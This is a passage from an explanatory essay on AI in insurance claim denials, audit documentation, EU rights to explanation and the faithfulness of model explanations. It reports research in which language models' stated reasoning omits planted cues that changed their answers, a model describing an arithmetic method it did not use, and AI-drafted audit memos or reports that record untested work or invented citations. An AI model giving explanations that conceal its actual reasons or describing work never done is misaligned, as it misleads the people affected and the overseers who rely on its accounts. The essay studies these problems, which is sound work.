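The patients make an unusual claim for damages in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). They argue that they overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known that software would replace the promised review. On this argument, having a person decide is worth money whatever the outcome. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed it to add that defence on 1 September 2026, according to the court's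 *Minute Entry* (2026). She also gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the later stages. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May had given the patients until 31 December to ask for a class action and set December 2027 as the earliest time for a trial, but both dates may have moved.

### A second and a fifth per claim

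UnitedHealth denies that software made its decisions. The lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, concerns whether a doctor's approval amounted to a decision. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) dates these denials to 2022. At that speed, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 7,500 hours at the ninety seconds that the benefits official spent.

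The doctors used a system called PxDx. Cigna called the ProPublica article misleading and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how and when it uses the system. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead. The patients say their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. According to Courthouse News, Drozd thought that counting a director who merely "pushes the button" as meeting this promise would conflict with the plan's plain language. He dismissed the claims for the denied benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. As in the UnitedHealth case, the complaint about who decided was easier to sustain than the complaint that the decision was wrong. Drozd was ruling on allegations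 too, so nobody has yet proved how the reviews worked.

By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked to make the patients' class-action brief due on 29 October. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### What insurers may leave to software

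Whatever a plan has promised, Medicare requires a Medicare Advantage insurer to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but cannot end the care because of the prediction alone. They must check the patient's condition first.

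California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar rule to the health insurers that the state regulates. AI may not base a decision solely on data about a group, and only a licensed doctor or another competent professional may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Other states have followed with different wording:

| State | In force | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2025 | Automated systems may not make a refusal, even in part |
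| Maryland | 2025 | AI must consider the individual patient and may not refuse care |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal and exercise independent judgement |

Nebraska's rule has the same weakness as the word "solely" in European data protection law. Arizona's rule comes closest to addressing the PxDx allegations. But if other judges agree with Tunheim about federal law, none of these statutes will help people with Medicare Advantage plans, and state insurance law doesn't apply to many large employers that pay for their workers' care directly.

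Traditional Medicare rarely requires approval before treatment, but in January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, WISeR, to test the use of AI in such approvals. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and certain nerve stimulators. A qualified clinician must review a request before a company can recommend refusing it, and the provider may resubmit a refused request.

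The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, so they have a financial interest in their clinicians agreeing when the software suggests a refusal. Medicare reduces this problem by adjusting the payments for quality. Still, figures on how often the clinicians overrule the software would be better evidence of real review than their job titles.

### Why a good prediction cannot refuse care

Even if UnitedHealth proved that nH Predict forecasts the length of rehabilitation stays almost perfectly, it would not have shown that a particular patient no longer needed care on the twentieth day. Some of the past patients whose records were used to make the forecast may also have gone home because their insurer stopped paying, in which case an accurate forecast would partly repeat those refusals to pay.

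In medicine, a result without a reason is accepted more readily when someone can give the reason at the next step, as the eye specialist can, or when a doctor gave it earlier, as in Utah. A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home may have to leave within days. To appeal, the patient needs to know the insurer's reason, such as a belief that they can climb stairs, so that their doctor can reply that they can't.

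The rules are much looser about approvals. California's law doesn't stop an insurer from letting software approve a claim instantly and without explanation, since the patient has nothing to contest. Mistaken approvals waste money and can expose patients to treatment they don't need, but few patients will complain that an approval came without a reason.

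## Auditing: whether another auditor could follow the reasoning

An insurer that refuses to pay for care must give the patient a reason, but an investor who relies on an audit gets little explanation. Most audit opinions use the standard wording that a company's accounts give a true and fair view or, in the American version, present its position fairly in all material respects. An error is material if it is big enough to affect a reader's decisions. The auditor's reasons for the opinion are in confidential working papers that investors never see.

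Most people who read that file are other auditors. Supervisors review it before the firm issues the opinion, next year's team uses it to plan, and the regulator's inspectors may ask for it later. Investors could lose money because of a bad opinion, but they depend on inspectors to question the reasons behind it.

### The experienced-auditor test

Auditors in much of the world work under ISA 230, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) that national regulators adopt. The text in the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013) requires a file that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand:

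- what work the team did, when and how much of it;
- the results and the evidence;
- the significant issues, the conclusions on them, and the significant judgements behind those conclusions.

IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), the Irish edition of the standard, defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical experience and a reasonable understanding of auditing, the relevant rules, the company's business environment and the accounting issues in its industry.

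The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has almost the same test in its own standard, *AS 1215*, an amended version of which takes effect on 15 December 2026. Both standards also require the file to identify who did the work and who reviewed it, and to deal with significant evidence against the auditor's conclusion. An auditor who leaves that evidence out breaks the standard even if the opinion turns out to be right.

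Neither standard accepts a spoken explanation on its own as support for the work. American firms must also close the file within 14 days of releasing their report, down from 45 days before the changes in the Federal Register (2024). Anyone who adds a document later must record the date, their name and the reason. These rules resemble the *Chenery* rule against after-the-fact justification but are less strict, because a firm with an incomplete file may still use other written evidence to prove that it did the work at the time.

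The test depends on what a reader can understand, which suits the adequate-text view. But ISA 230 also gives auditors a reason to do the writing themselves. It says that documenting significant judgements helps to "reinforce the quality of the judgment", and that preparing a summary of the significant issues may help the auditor to consider them. Judges make the same argument for writing their own reasons.

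### Scepticism, signatures and the second partner

Auditors must exercise professional scepticism, which means questioning what the company tells them and assessing the evidence critically. If a finance director attributes a jump in December sales to one large order, a sceptical auditor asks for the order, the delivery record and the payment. Under ISA 230, there is no single way to document scepticism, but a test of a manager's answer is good evidence of it. A language model can easily write that the team challenged the explanation, but that statement is useful only if the audit file also contains the delivery record.

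Investors get some reasoning about the hardest parts of an audit. Under the international standards, auditors of listed companies describe "key audit matters", the most significant issues in the audit, and how they dealt with them. The American equivalent, "critical audit matters", covers material items that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. A bank's auditor might explain how it tested the bank's estimate of bad loans. These passages are useful but give readers only a small part of the evidence.

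In the UK, the lead partner signs the audit report personally on behalf of the firm. In the US, the firm signs and names the partner in a separate public filing. Before the firm issues an opinion on a listed company, a second partner, or someone of similar standing who did not work on the audit, reviews the main judgements. This reviewer relies largely on the file and conversations with the team, so if a model wrote a persuasive memo and the lead partner did not examine it properly, the reviewer might well approve it too.

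### Forty entries out of 100,000

A journal entry records a transaction or an adjustment in a company's ledger. Because managers can use false entries to invent sales or hide costs, auditors test some of them for fraud. Suppose an AI tool reads 100,000 entries and picks 40 as unusual. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), worked through a similar case in the guidance it published in June 2025. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) is not binding, but applying it together with the two standards gives a fairly clear list:

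| | On the audit file | Held centrally by the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Its purpose and version, and any settings the team changed | Why the firm chose the model, how it tested it, and how it handled bias |
| The data | How the team checked that the ledger was complete and accurate | Which data the tool needs |
| The threshold | Any adjustment for this company, with the reason | How the firm set the scores and the cut-off |
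| The 40 entries | Which they were, why the tool picked them, and the evidence for each | Guidance on interpreting the results |
| The other 99,960 | Other fraud tests, and any sign that the tool missed something | The tool's known limits and test results |
| The judgement | Why the team concluded that the entries were not fraudulent | None |

The team must first establish that the 100,000 entries are the whole ledger. If the company left out everything the finance director had posted, the tool could rank the rest perfectly and still miss the fraud. A standard check is to add the year's entries to the opening balances and see whether the totals match the closing balances.

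The tool picked 40 entries because of where the firm set the threshold. In the FRC's example, each entry's score combines the AI model's measure of how unusual it is with the results of fixed rules, such as one that flags odd combinations of accounts. The firm needs these rules because the model only detects entries that are unusual for that company, and a false entry that someone posts every week may look normal. An experienced auditor would want to know why the firm chose a threshold that produced 40 entries and not 400, and the time the team had available would be a poor reason.

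AS 1215 lets auditors describe some selections by a rule, such as all cheques over $10,000 in October. Anyone with the ledger can apply that rule again. An AI score is harder to reproduce because it depends on the tool's version, its settings and the other entries. If the model keeps learning, the selection may be impossible to repeat. The firm in the FRC's example prevents this by freezing its deep learning model before using it on live audits.

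For each of the 40 entries, the tool should show which features made it unusual, such as its value or the time of posting. If the tool uses a neural network, this explanation may be only an approximation produced afterwards by another program, which the FRC accepts. This is reasonable because the team uses the explanation only to decide what to investigate, and relies on an invoice or a payment record to prove that an entry is genuine.

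The entries the tool did not pick are harder to check. If five of them are fraudulent, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 0.3% chance of including even one, and a sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance. The firm can't learn much about missed frauds by sampling these entries, so it has to rely on other fraud tests and on trials in which it plants false entries in a ledger and counts how many the tool finds. This approach follows the tested-system view. Its weakness is that planted frauds resemble only the frauds somebody has thought of.

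The FRC's example also shows why the team can't simply tick off the 40. The tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting, but the team finds the values are correct. That suggests the other entries with the same description, which the tool passed, may be the odd ones. The team investigates and finds genuine transactions with the wrong description. It then records why it believes the problem goes no further.

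### When a language model writes the memo

Suppose the same company expects to pay £30 million in warranty claims, and the auditor must decide whether that estimate is reasonable. A language model reads the claims history, the company's calculation and last year's working papers, then drafts the memo. An experienced auditor could follow every step of the draft, which sets out the evidence, considers and rejects a higher failure rate, and concludes that the estimate is reasonable.

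A working paper is also a record of the work the team did. If the memo describes the team comparing the estimate with claims paid after the year end, the team must have made that comparison. The model may have included the sentence only because last year's memo contained it. Under AS 1215 the file must demonstrate that the work "was in fact performed", so a description of a test that nobody did is a false record, even if the conclusion is sensible.

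The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers language models and AI agents. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC called it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance warns about omissions, distortions and faulty reasoning as well as hallucinations. Auditors can also misuse a correct output, for example by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of the contracts as a whole.

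The guidance gives two worked examples that involve very different amounts of human review. In one, a model summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor must still read the minutes to check the summary. In the other, a tool scores sales contracts for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly, and the team tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody checks each contract's score, so the firm depends heavily on its earlier trials of the tool. The FRC lets firms reduce review when a tool performs well in trials and staff know how to use it.

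In neither example does a model write up the auditor's own judgement. The FRC's closest advice is that someone reviewing an AI-drafted list of risks might identify the risks independently and then compare. By the same approach, the auditor would estimate the likely warranty claims before opening the draft memo.

An inspector may not be able to tell whether that happened. The FRC's 2025 guidance suggests keeping the prompts for tools that assess risk or gather evidence. For other tools, including those that draft working papers, the team may not have to record any use of AI if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the opinion without knowing about it. ISA 230 also lets auditors discard superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. A firm could therefore keep the finished memo and discard the model's draft, leaving the inspector no way to know whether the auditor had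 changed it. Discarding drafts was harmless when people wrote them all, but firms should now keep the model's draft of any memo about a significant judgement.

### Whether the tools improve audits

Firms that rely on trials of their tools should also check whether the tools improve real audits. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six largest UK firms formally measured this. They mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, typically to manage software licences. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in their approval paperwork, while the others left this to training and guidance. The firms answered in 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids, so their practice may have improved since.

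Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG's UK head of audit quality called assessing AI's effect "a subjective matter". She added that KPMG carefully monitored adoption and wanted every auditor to use AI on every audit. Adoption figures don't measure quality, but some of AI's effect on it can be measured. For example, a firm could give two teams the same old audit file with planted errors, let only one team use the tool, and compare how many errors each team finds.

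American rules deal with AI less directly. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* explains that the PCAOB's technology amendments do not specifically cover AI, so firms assume that older standards permit it if they validate their tools properly. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that PCAOB member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed guidance on validating and documenting AI. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB to seek public input on standard setting agenda for first time* reports that in mid-2026 the PCAOB was still researching whether it needed new guidance or standards on technology. Its new quality control standard for firms, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026.

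Professional bodies have offered advice in the meantime. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an October practice aid from the American Institute of CPAs. Under the aid, lead partners should understand the AI tools on their audits, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* notes that British accountancy bodies took the same position on responsibility in a draft ethics statement in June. The IAASB proposed a new standard on audit evidence in 2022, partly to reflect new technology, and later combined that work with a revision of its standards on responding to risk.

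### A refund in Australia

There is little public evidence of AI causing a bad audit. Barbour (2026) points out in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* that the FRC's 2026 guidance was not a response to faults it had found. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* reports that in December 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, warned about relying too much on AI but also said that early inspection results for the largest firms had improved. Neither statement shows whether AI has caused or prevented mistakes. An inspector who doesn't know that a model drafted a memo would probably record a fault in it as an ordinary one.

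The best-known warning comes from an audit firm's consulting work. In 2025 Deloitte Australia refunded part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a government report on the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic, had noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. The government said the recommendations had not changed.

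The report was not a financial audit, so the standards on audit working papers did not apply to it. But Rudge could find the errors only because he knew the subject and the government had published the report, whereas no outside expert gets to read an audit file this way.

### A record of checking

Suppose an inspector finds a note attached to the warranty memo, signed by an audit manager who compared every figure and quotation with its source and found no errors. The file is complete on the adequate-text view, because the memo contains reasons that the sources support and another auditor can follow. On the personal-reasons view, however, the file contains no auditor's reasons, because the manager confirmed the facts but never decided whether the estimate was reasonable.

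For the 40 journal entries, a record of checking is enough. The tool selected the entries, and the documents behind each one establish whether it is genuine. The firm's trials must still justify the selection, but nobody needs to reconstruct the reasoning behind it.

The warranty estimate needs more than a check that the memo's figures match their sources. Every figure could match while the estimate was £10 million too low, because the company has launched a new product and the old failure rates are a poor guide to it. Deciding whether those rates still apply is a significant judgement, and ISA 230 requires the file to explain it. In the background to *AS 1215*, the PCAOB took a similar position on an older shortcut, saying that auditors who initial the steps on a list of planned work must still support those initials with proper documentation.

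The manager could add a short note instead of rewriting the memo. If the note explained why the old failure rates suit the new product, or what evidence would have changed the conclusion, the file would record some reasoning as well as the checking. A model could write that note too, but the inspector can ask the manager to explain it. The explanation can't replace missing documentation, but a manager who has never thought about the new product will find it hard to give one.

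## Whether the reasons an AI system states are the real ones

An inspector can ask an audit manager why the old failure rates suit a new product. The language model that drafted the memo can also answer that question fluently, but nothing guarantees that its answer describes what produced the memo's conclusion. For some automated decisions, European law now requires an account of how the decision was actually made.

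### A ten-euro phone contract

Relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, however, describes CK's credit score as good. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, but Dun & Bradstreet withheld some of it as a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the law. CK then had to seek enforcement of the ruling, and the Vienna court handling that dispute asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

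In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must give the person an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show what personal data the software used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the computation is enough, because most people could not follow either. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision. The judges suggested telling them how far different data would have changed the result, for example that an applicant with one fewer missed payment would have passed.

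A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see, so CK may still never learn how much weight each item carried. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) notes that the judges also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

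The words "actually applied" make this duty stricter in one respect than the ordinary duty to give reasons. Courts usually reject reasons that an agency composed after the event, but they don't ask for proof that the official acted on the original reasons. Dun & Bradstreet can't satisfy the judgment with a plausible account of how a sensible lender might have assessed CK. The right applies only to decisions that count as automated under Article 22, so an organisation may avoid it by showing that a person took a real part in the decision.

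### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a person's right under the AI Act to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must affect them seriously and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is not limited to decisions based "solely" on the system's output, so it could help a claimant whose refusal an official had properly reviewed. But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR.

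Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that they would have this right from 2 August 2026. Formally, they now have it. When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, it delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, which is part of Chapter IX, and that chapter began to apply on 2 August with most of the Act.

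The delayed sections, however, include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and they don't apply to the systems in Article 86 until 2 December 2027. A company can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The company has the better argument because of the amended Article 111. Under that article, if a high-risk system reached the market before the delayed sections apply, the Act binds its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. This covers every high-risk system now in use. Article 86 is formally in force, but it will probably help almost nobody before December 2027. People assessed by an older, unchanged system may wait longer, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

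No court has settled the point. Two cases before the Court of Justice concern Article 86 of the EU AI Act. In one, a Bulgarian consumer who did not pay a telecoms company's bills objects to how its software calculated the fees (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) concluded in May that neither case could yet succeed on that article. Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has given borrowers a more useful right. They can ask for an explanation whenever a creditworthiness check involved automated processing, even if a person was involved too (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026).

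### One score, two explanations

To obey the Court of Justice, a company has to work out which data mattered, and standard methods can disagree about that. Suppose a fraud-scoring system gives every claimant 10 points, adds 60 if the claimant has recently changed bank account, address or both, and adds 20 for a late form. The agency investigates anyone who scores above 50. A claimant who has recently changed both account and address and sent the form late scores 90.

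One method removes each factor in turn and records how far the score falls. Another calculates Shapley values, the basis of the popular tool SHAP. This second method starts from a claimant with none of the three factors, puts them in one at a time in every possible order, and averages the points each one adds. The new bank account adds 60 points when it comes before the new address and none when it comes after, so its average is 30.

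| Factor | Points lost if removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| New bank account | 0 | 30 |
| New address | 0 | 30 |
| Late form | 20 | 20 |

The late form was the only fact that mattered under the first method and the one that mattered least under the second. Both calculations are correct. The first measures what would happen if one fact were different, while the second divides among the facts the 80 points that separate this claimant from one who scores 10. An agency could therefore truthfully report the first column to avoid discussing its suspicion of people who move house.

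Neither column shows the claimant that the score would have dropped below 50 only if both the new account and the new address were removed. Varying the data, as the Court of Justice suggested, would also mislead this claimant if the agency varied one item at a time. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes the same problem in refusals based on several independent grounds, where fixing the one ground the explanation cites does not change the decision.

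This agency could publish its rule, but a system that combines hundreds of factors may have no rule short enough to publish. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that people may learn nothing new about a system from common explanation methods, including SHAP, unless they can first assume that the system is fairly simple or stable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that two nearly identical cases can get very different explanations for the same prediction, which is a problem for an agency that is supposed to treat like cases alike.

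The best objection to this system is that moving house is poor evidence of fraud, and even a perfect division of the points would leave that out. For this sort of reason, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that technical explanations alone don't satisfy the GDPR's right to contest a decision.

### Planting a cue

Language models give explanations in ordinary words, so the people affected can at least read them. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they often test faithfulness by planting a cue in the prompt.

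The researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question. Then they ask the same question with something added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the remark very probably caused the switch, because nothing else changed. They then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the professor.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention the cues that bias their answers. In one version, the right answer in every worked example was (A), which made the models more likely to choose (A) on the next question. The cues cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points, and the explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

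Those models are now obsolete. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of cue to test two newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue was longer on average, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more reliable.

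*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rate at which models mentioned the cue ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on a model's training than on its size. Cues that appealed to the user's opinion were among those the models mentioned least, at 53.9%. Benefit files often contain this kind of cue, such as a supervisor's note that the claim looks weak.

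The rates are worse for the final answer, which is the text a claimant would receive. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models followed a misleading cue. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the cue but the final answer did not. The figure was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best rate in Young's test. An agency that keeps the letter to the claimant but deletes the model's reasoning may be deleting the more informative record.

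A rate of 25% covers only the cases in which a planted cue worked, on exam questions very different from a benefit claim, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of a model's everyday explanations are false. Such rates also depend on how researchers classify the answers. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats how to measure faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and can disagree.

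*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result from another kind of test. Other models read a model's explanation of one decision, then predicted what it would decide after a detail of the case changed. The explanations improved the predictions. When an explanation misled, it usually seemed to be because the model had difficulty putting the relevant considerations into words, and seldom because it was trying to hide social bias. An agency could use such explanations to understand its model in general, but a claimant would still not know whether the explanation in their own letter was misleading.

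Agencies can't easily compare AI products on whether the reasons they state are the real ones. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI report different tests.

### Authorities that did no work

Unlike exam answers, legal reasons name the rule that is supposed to decide the case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether that rule affected a model's decision by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the law the model had to apply. For instance, if prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, a model should probably find a breach of the right to private life but not of the ban on torture.

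Seven open-weight models, when told to name the governing authority, named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. But on material from the European Court of Human Rights and the U.S. Supreme Court, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time. In one part of the human rights test, just rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts can breach two articles or neither. The samples were small, at about 30 cases per model for each comparison, and the models were far weaker than the best now available. The most dramatic result was that at most 22% of answers changed when the researchers replaced a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe". It is also the least persuasive, because they left the surrounding text in place, and a good lawyer could often pick the right holding from that text without the name.

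In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, when a model gave a missing fact as its reason for rejecting an option, Rastogi (2026) supplied the fact and asked again. In one group of small models, the added fact affected the choice more than an irrelevant sentence did, but in a second group it made no clear difference. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the fact was already there. An AI system with that fault might refuse a benefit claim for lack of a medical certificate that is in the file.

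An official who compares the letter with the file will catch the false complaint, but won't learn whether a true statement influenced the result. A system's stated reasoning may also look much the same when its result changes. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), most of the models produced nearly the same step-by-step reasoning when they reached opposite answers to the same question.

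### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one, which justifies the answer but is not how the model reached it.

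The researchers could also test a suspected cause by changing it. When they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its output was "Austin". When they replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a model's own statement of its reasons, because it shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

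But the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even those explanations covered only part of the computation. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, and a disability claim can be hundreds of pages long.

Reading a model's internal states takes less work than altering them, but it proves less. Sadhu and colleagues did this at the end of each sentence to see when a verdict settled. In every case the model had named the authority before that point, but this offers little reassurance because the models nearly always repeated the question in their opening sentence. The researchers stress that they did not show whether the authority caused the verdict. To show that, they would have had to alter the model's internal representation of the authority, as the Anthropic team did with Texas. Interpretability can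 sometimes prove that a particular factor influenced an answer, but it can't yet prove that a refusal letter gives the whole cause, or that nationality played no part.

### How well people explain themselves

People also give reasons that did not cause their choices. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best, and 40% chose the pair on the far right while 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a plausible cause for their choices, much as an onlooker would, instead of observing the actual one.

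The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks objected in 2014 that shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right, preferring each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the last. If so, a shopper who cited the quality of the final pair would have been reporting the comparison correctly, and position would have affected the choice only by setting the order of comparison.

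Choice-blindness experiments are harder to explain away. In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of these trials. In the rest, they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the wrong photograph had, such as earrings. In a 2012 study, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69% missed at least one of two reversals. Many then argued for the opposite of their original answers.

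These were quick choices by people with nothing at stake, and an official who has spent an hour on a medical report may know much better why they refused the claim. But professional training doesn't remove the problem. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, a defendant's sympathetic character swayed federal judges who never mentioned it in their written reasons. If the only test is whether stated reasons are the real ones, the complaint that machines are held to a double standard has some merit.

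A mistaken reason can affect a person's later decisions. In later experiments by the choice-blindness researchers, people who had been given the face they had not chosen tended to prefer it when they chose again. An official who tells a claimant that walking 200 metres shows fitness for work may similarly apply that ground to the next claim, even if it did not decide the first. A model has no record of the letters it wrote for other claimants unless the agency supplies them.

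### Whether a reason has to be the cause

Most of the law on giving reasons doesn't require an account of what caused the decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision. A court normally takes the stated grounds as the agency's grounds and asks whether they are good enough.

Courts' trust in the reasons officials give has limits. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and the majority called the stated reason contrived. So an official need not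 know every influence on a decision, but must sincerely hold the reason they give. A model can't meet that condition in any obvious sense, so the person who signs the decision has to meet it.

The actual causes of a decision matter much more when someone suspects that it relied on a forbidden factor. The Dutch tax authority's scores were higher for people with dual nationality, and a letter about a missing receipt could have been accurate without mentioning that nationality had affected the score. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation can make a biased decision look principled. A model's own statement that nationality was irrelevant would be poor evidence. A better test, which nobody can perform on an official, would be to change the nationality in a thousand files, run the model again and compare the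 results.

Supporters of the tested-system view would ask for this experiment, and they don't need the model's explanations. On the adequate-text view, the letter needs to be correct about the law and the file, whatever caused the result. Checking the letter against both is enough to expose the false complaints in Rastogi's test, which were a third of the total, but it misses a hidden bias whenever the file also contains a respectable ground for refusal.

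On the personal-reasons view, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model's output would be inadequate, because it would report how the model reached a result and not why the official did. The evidence about stockings and faces is a problem for this view, because officials may not know why they reached a result either. The best answer is to require only that officials weigh the evidence before concluding, which they can do without being able to explain their own thinking correctly.

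Under the adoption view, how much faithfulness matters depends on whether the official decided before using the model. If the official read the medical report, decided to refuse and then asked for a draft, the cause of the model's wording hardly matters. If the official refused because the model recommended it, whatever caused the recommendation also influenced the decision, and the official can endorse the letter without knowing that cause.

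## Whether human review catches the machine's mistakes

An official who can't tell why a model recommended refusing a claim can still check the recommendation against the file. The adoption view relies on this check. If reviewers usually miss the model's mistakes, adopting a draft gives the claimant someone to hold responsible but little protection from a wrong decision.

### Fifty wrong letters in a thousand

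Suppose a language model drafts 1,000 benefit letters and 50 of them reach the wrong result. An official reviews them all and fixes 30% of the wrong ones, or 15 letters. The official also wrongly changes 1% of the 950 correct letters, which adds about ten errors. About 45 wrong letters still go out. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 167 hours, or roughly 30 hours for each net error removed.

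The table shows how many letters are wrong after review at other catch rates, and how many are wrong if the model makes only 10 mistakes. In each case, the official still introduces errors into 1% of the correct letters.

| Wrong drafts caught | 50 wrong at the start | 10 wrong at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 19 |
| 30% | 45 | 17 |
| 60% | 30 | 14 |
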